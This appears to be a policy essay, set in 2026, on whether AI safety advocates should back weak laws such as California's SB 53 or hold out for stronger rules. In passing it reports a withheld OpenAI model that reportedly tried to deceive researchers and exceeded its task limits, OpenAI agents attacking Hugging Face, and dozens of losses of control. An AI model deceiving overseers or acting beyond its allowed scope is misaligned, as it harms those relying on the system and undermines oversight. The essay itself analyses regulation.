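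This was the kind of correctable regulation Collingridge wanted. Officials had imposed milder restrictions after similar incidents in May, saw that they had not worked, and tightened them. They didn't need a new law because Waymo needs a permit to operate, and the department changed that permit, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. No American frontier developer needs a comparable permit to train or release a model. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California had no permit to change, so its Attorney General had to ask a court to order changes.

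Schools have also refused AI. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. An institution can evidently still reject a product that many of its members use. But schools have little control over what students do at home, and these bans don't limit developers.

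On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and exceeded the limits of its tasks. The decision shows that a company can choose to hold back a model despite commercial pressure, but OpenAI gave up fairly little. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, as Gangwar notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), so its customers lost only an upgrade. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). Cancelling a release also does not remove the risk from using a model inside the company, where the July attack began.

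#### From one product to a whole technology

In all three cases, people could still use something similar. Waymo's passengers could travel by city streets, students could use a chatbot at home, and OpenAI's customers still had GPT-6 Astra. These alternatives made it easy to stop, but they also meant the decisions did little to change the direction of AI. Similarly, a city in 1960 could have closed one street to cars without much trouble, but its residents would have depended on cars just as much afterward.

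Redirecting the technology would be much harder. Suppose a government wanted all developers to replace autonomous agents with systems that ask a person to approve each step. Customers could not avoid the cost of the change by switching to another company, and every developer might earn less from computers it had already agreed to pay for. People could keep using agents built on open-weight models, including models from other countries.

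However, much of what legislators are now considering requires control only over particular products. A power to block one unsafe release, which Senate negotiators discussed in September, resembles California's power over Waymo. Governments could probably still block releases of hosted models if they gave an agency the authority before it was needed. A cap on recursive self-improvement would come closer to redirecting the whole technology, and it will become more expensive to impose as developers sign more contracts for computing power they expect to use for automated research.

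## Whether safety advocates should take a weak law now or hold out for a better one

Governments could still adopt many of the rules that safety advocates want, but the more ambitious ones will cost more as developers sign more contracts. Advocates rarely get to choose among these rules, because a legislature usually offers one bill, often much weaker than they think the danger requires. They can campaign for it, oppose it, or spend their time on something else. The right choice depends largely on whether the weak law would help them win stronger rules later or would become the strictest law they can get.

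### Four strategies

#### Take what can pass

In California, outside groups can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. SB 53's sponsors were Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Encode AI (2025) argued in a July press release that the bill would write into law the promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, and so "level the playing field". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said that California should "act now and get this done" while national leaders "dither".

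A bill's supporters naturally don't dwell on what it lacks in a press release. But Encode, Olle's group and Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, had also backed SB 1047. After the governor vetoed it, they pursued the parts he might sign.

#### Hold out for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, wants far more than disclosure. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours first building an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and then halting frontier development. MIRI's *Summary* of this agenda treats light-touch regulation as a separate path, on which governments mostly let AI companies do as they see fit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,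 proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications.

Somebody with these goals might regard a transparency law as a distraction or false comfort. Rob Eleveld, co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, made a similar complaint about SB 1047 while it was still before the legislature, arguing in *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* that lobbyists had weakened the bill so much that it might have no real effect on safety. SB 53 is weaker still and sets no standard that a model must meet. Yet when Newsom signed it, his office said it installed "commonsense guardrails" and would help build public trust (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025).

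But people who want a halt don't have to oppose weaker laws. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until somebody proves it safe. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* (2026), he still welcomes weak laws. His main worry is that they take up time advocates could have spent on stronger ones. Publicly supporting SB 53 took hardly any time, though, and he points out that the bill was not competing with a stronger one. He would put most of his own effort into strong rules, but he calls the arguments for that choice "far from definitive".

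#### Wait and save political capital

Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that advocates had pushed for binding rules too early. A law against future dangers imposes paperwork immediately and brings benefits only later, so it is unlikely to be popular. To win support for it, advocates have to describe frightening scenarios, and they lose credibility if those scenarios don't happen when predicted. Leicht thought advocates had already lost credibility this way over AI-designed pathogens, after some officials came to see the risk as more urgent than the evidence justified. A failed bill also leaves opponents who know one another and can organise faster next time.

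He would rather have spent those years building government bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which gained expertise and met little resistance. He acknowledges that his argument assumes dangers will grow smoothly enough to give clear warnings. He thinks advocates who believed that 2023 and 2024 were their only chance should have pushed even harder.

#### Build capacity first

Winter and Bullock also want to build institutions before imposing strict rules, but they would require disclosure right away. They would start with transparency laws and confidential reports to government, then add outside audits. They think the burden would be tiny. A reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each email the government once every few months.

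Capacity-building also appeals to people who want much stricter laws. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock wrote that measures such as a treaty against frontier development had "no realistic chance" of becoming law soon, so even people who support such measures should back capacity-building in the meantime. No such measure has passed, but politicians have become much more willing to propose them. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

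Bullock (2026) separately argues that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies will be better off with a government that can write competent, targeted rules.

Proponents of these strategies disagree less about SB 53 than about how to spend the following year. Dickens supports laws of this kind, as do Winter and Bullock, and by July 2025 even Leicht favoured whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports.

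### How a weak law could become a foothold

#### Information

A transparency law may give legislators the facts they need to write a stronger one. The best evidence for this would be a stricter rule that officials proposed because of something they read in the required reports. If the facts behind the next law came from journalists, victims or lawsuits instead, that would be evidence against this idea.

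California's public record is weak on this point. OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state got the larger number through an investigation under older laws. New York's act doesn't apply until January 2027, so it has produced no reports. In Congress, sponsors of new bills cited the Hugging Face attack, which didn't become public through a reporting law.

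#### Agencies

A first law also makes an office responsible for the subject. If this helps, legislators will probably give the same office more power later. If it doesn't, the office will file reports that nobody uses, and legislators will bypass it when they want something done.

California now offers some evidence that taking a weak law first helps. On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to cap the computing power that large developers use to build more capable systems. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives SB 53's reports, would set the limits. New York's new office can already make disclosure rules but has not yet shown how it will use that power. Congress has no comparable regulator to build on, and the Sanders bill would create a Department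 of Artificial Intelligence.

An office may have the powers it needs but lack qualified staff. Winter and Bullock doubt that states can securely process detailed technical reports or make much use of them. Their doubt seems reasonable for an office that mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

#### Drafting experience

If legislators learn from the faults of earlier laws, later bills should repair those faults instead of copying them. New York shortened California's reporting deadline but kept its narrow list of incidents. The June 2026 draft in Congress reused much of the state laws' framework but dropped the requirement of actual harm. California is only now starting to revise its own law.

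#### Precedent

Psychologists have studied a "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Dickens cites a 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues that found mixed results, some in the opposite direction. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about legislators, who have to answer to voters, donors and party leaders.

Better evidence would be a government adopting a stronger version of a weak law without a disaster in between. Illinois comes close, because its act added yearly outside audits to SB 53's framework, and Governor Pritzker signed it ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The June draft in Congress also included audits. Other news about AI may have influenced both, so they can't be credited to SB 53 alone.

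California did not strengthen SB 53 in the ten months before the break-in, and New York weakened its bill to roughly match California's law. So a precedent can help a state that has no law, but it can also weaken a stronger bill that a state was about to pass.

### How a weak law could become a ceiling

#### Satisfied demand

Legislators may feel they have dealt with a problem once they have passed a law on it, which Dickens calls "regulation fatigue". If this is a serious obstacle, we should expect officials to cite the weak law when they refuse a stronger one, and we should expect the refusal to last.

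California's SB 53 did not satisfy legislators for long. Newsom's office defended the law in early September 2026, but by late October legislators were calling for "comprehensive" safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). New York better fits the theory that a weak law can take the place of a stronger one, because Governor Hochul accepted a transparency law instead of a ban on unreasonable risk, though she might otherwise have vetoed the bill. Congress has passed neither a weak law nor a strong one, so rejecting a weak law doesn't by itself create votes for a better one.

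A distant deadline, like a weak rule, can give legislators a reason not to act. If SB 53 had kept its draft clause requiring audits starting in 2030, legislators elsewhere might have said that audits were already planned.

#### A template for preemption

OpenAI describes its approach to state laws as "reverse federalism". As The Next Web explains it, states adopt compatible protections while Congress argues, and those protections eventually become the national standard. This could spread a good rule across the country or lock in a weak one, depending on whether the federal bill lets states pass stricter laws.

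The evidence from Congress is mixed. The June draft would have barred states from setting stricter rules on developing models, while the November proposals would allow them. California supplied the template, and New York adopted most of its wording, which made it easier to present as a national consensus.

#### Lost credibility

Leicht's concern about false alarms would gain support if legislators cited failed predictions as a reason to reject new bills, and lose support if the predicted harms arrived and former sceptics changed their minds.

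In California, events have mostly helped the advocates. Opponents of SB 1047 called its concerns hypothetical in 2024, and two years later OpenAI was asking the state for stricter rules on models in testing. New York provides little evidence, because Hochul said she objected to vague duties, not exaggerated dangers. In Congress, sponsors of the House bills have cited the break-in as evidence that earlier warnings were right. But the break-in confirmed warnings about hacking and loss of control, not about engineered pathogens, so advocates who relied on warnings about pathogens could still face the consequences Leicht describes.

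This problem also affects strict bills more than transparency laws. Advocates of a ban on unsafe releases have to argue that a serious danger is near, while advocates of disclosure only have to show that the government doesn't know what is happening inside the companies.

### Preparing a strong law for the next incident

Advocates could also write a strong bill now and wait for an event that makes it possible to pass. The political scientist John Kingdon set out the theory behind this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three processes that run largely independently:

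- Officials come to see some condition as a problem.
- Specialists develop proposals.
- Politics changes, for example through an election or a shift in public mood.

A "policy window" is a chance to join a recognized problem, a workable proposal and political support, and it often opens after a disaster or a change of government. It may soon close because attention moves on or nobody has a workable proposal ready. It can also close because officials believe they have already acted, so accepting a weak law just after an incident could end the chance of a stronger one.

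American drug law shows how well preparation can work. Congress had been considering a replacement for its weak 1906 law since 1933. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. The old law did not require safety testing, so officials could seize the medicine only because "elixir" wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. Congress passed a much stronger law within a year.

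The case also supports the foothold view, since the 1906 law had given the government inspectors who could track down the medicine. But 32 years passed between the two laws, and the most important new rule, that manufacturers must show a drug is safe before selling it, was not in the main bill before the deaths. The existing bill gave legislators something to amend quickly, much as the EU's draft AI Act did when ChatGPT appeared.

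Prepared proposals can also pass with too little scrutiny. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it included surveillance powers that officials had sought for years. Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005 so legislators could reconsider them, but they changed little and made 14 permanent.

An AI law written for an emergency could raise similar problems. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could abuse them. They point to a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Such powers might be essential in a real emergency, so a prepared bill should specify who can use them, on what evidence, for how long, and how a company can appeal.

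#### What happened to the prepared text in 2026

When the Hugging Face attack became public, California already had SB 1047 on file, and Congress received the FRONTIER Act the same week. Neither government had passed a new frontier safety law by early December. In Kingdon's terms, there was a recognized problem and there were proposals to address it, but the political conditions for passing them were missing. California's legislature was also near the end of its session when the attack became public.

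In California, the opportunity to legislate lasted long enough for a second attempt. On 7 December, 139 days after OpenAI's disclosure, legislators introduced a package that included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Becker's bill would also let officials limit how a developer uses models to automate AI research inside the company, but only after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls these "speed limits". The limits would resemble the adaptive limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend if officials adjust them as evidence arrives.

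Becker's approach is easier to correct than the Sanders bill's permanent ban on superintelligence. Dickens's ban, which would end if somebody proved the technology safe, falls between the two. A permanent ban is harder to weaken under commercial pressure, which its supporters would count as an advantage. But it depends on today's legislators being right about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

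Advocates can support a weak bill while keeping a strong one ready, even if their group is small. Preparing the strong bill takes little effort compared with a legislative campaign, and they can improve the text as evidence arrives. Relying only on the strong bill is much riskier, because it depends on an incident bad enough to move politicians but mild enough to leave time for a response.

### Should an advocate have backed SB 53 in September 2025?

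Suppose an advocate for strict safety rules had to decide in mid-September 2025 whether to back SB 53 or hold out for a stronger bill. The legislature had passed SB 53 with votes from both parties, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from Senator Scott Wiener's office, but Newsom had not yet signed it. If he did, California would become the first US state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI, as the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* noted.

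The bill's weaknesses were public. A California Assembly analysis listed late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, and made assessments of risk from internal use confidential. Another amendment stopped cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

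#### The case for holding out

The best reason to hold out was that California's weaker bill, SB 53, would give New York's Governor Hochul an easy alternative to the stricter RAISE Act. The New York legislature had passed that act, but she had not yet decided whether to sign it. Advocates could also have worried that Congress would copy SB 53 and bar the states from doing more.

Advocates in California had little reason to wait for a stronger bill. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and would remain governor until January 2027. A stronger bill passed under his successor would normally take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53. That delay alone would be enough reason to accept SB 53 for somebody who expected dangerous models by 2027, unless they thought disclosure was worthless.

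A veto of SB 53 would not necessarily have helped New York either, because Hochul might have concluded that even a modest law was too much for a governor to sign. The Senate had just rejected a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters were likely to try again, but they could do so whether or not California had a law.

#### Putting rough numbers on it

The earlier two-period example can give a rough threshold. There, a transparency law costing 0.1 either raised the chance of an effective later law from 0.4 to 0.6, a gain of 0.76, or lowered it to 0.3, a loss of 0.38. If f is the probability that the law is a foothold, backing it is worthwhile when:

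0.76f − 0.38(1 − f) > 0.1, or f > 0.42

So an advocate who thought the two outcomes equally likely should have backed SB 53. The numbers are invented, and someone who expected a larger loss in New York would need better odds to support the bill. But this advocate had little else to gain in California that year, and a letter of support would have taken an afternoon. Given what was known then, the better choice was to support SB 53 publicly, say clearly what was missing, and keep pressing Hochul to sign the stronger bill.

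#### What later events add

The worry about New York proved justified, since Hochul's amendments brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53. The audits Illinois added offset at least part of this, but it is unclear which effect was larger.

Encode and the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, are now co-sponsoring an Assembly bill on safety standards, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Both also sponsor Becker's bill, along with Attorney General Bonta. Accepting less in 2025 evidently did not end their influence or stop them from seeking more. But the incidents of 2026 probably did more than SB 53 to make these bills possible, so this is only modest evidence that SB 53 made further legislation easier.

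Wiener complained to Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. This is consistent with Wiener's support for SB 53, because a legislator can prefer the stricter bill and still think SB 53 is better than no law.

Later events also suggest that the narrow definition of an incident was the concession that mattered most. Within seven months of the law taking effect, the state read the definition as leaving out the Hugging Face attack. No public case has yet tested the penalties, although the penalty amendment looked dramatic. An advocate with time to fight one late amendment in 2025 should probably have fought for reports of incidents that hurt nobody. Advocates could have concluded this at the time from the bill's main purpose, which was to produce evidence.

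### What to look for in a weak bill

#### Room for stricter rules

A weak bill should leave other legislatures free to pass stronger ones. Winter and Bullock note that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so it is unlikely to revisit a mistake quickly. In their account, Congress had always decided how to regulate an emerging technology before displacing state rules on it, and the 2025 moratorium would have reversed that order.

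SB 53 mostly passes this test. It leaves other states and future Californian legislatures free to act, and its bar on city and county rules probably does little harm, because few local governments could evaluate a frontier model. A federal bill that banned stricter state rules would be much worse, unless the ban expired soon or the bill's duties were considerably stronger than SB 53's.

#### Reports that somebody can use

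Advocates can test a reporting rule by applying it to a real incident. A good rule would have required a report when OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May 2026, so it would need to cover escapes and near misses as well as injuries. The report should go to an office with the staff to understand it and the authority to ask follow-up questions.

The public needs some of this information too. Winter and Bullock recommend sending sensitive details to government in confidence and publishing the rest, so that researchers outside government can help interpret it. If everything stays confidential, legislators may never hear about the evidence meant to inform their next law. Someone independent should also be able to check how many incidents a company has had.

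#### Definitions that an agency can change

Winter and Bullock use SB 1047 to show how quickly a fixed definition can become outdated. In January 2025, four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million, excluding other development costs, which is far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

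A law could let an agency define which models or companies it covers. But agencies answer to voters less directly than legislators do, and a broad power over such an important technology could be misused. A narrow power would reduce this risk by letting the agency, for example, change the compute threshold or add a type of incident to the reporting list, but not create new duties. SB 53 doesn't give an agency this power, because its yearly review produces only advice.

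Few weak bills will have all three features, and advocates will sometimes have to trade one for another. Preserving room for stricter rules should usually take priority. Legislators can later fix a poor reporting rule or an outdated threshold if they still have the authority, but a state that Congress has barred from acting can only ask Congress to fix it.
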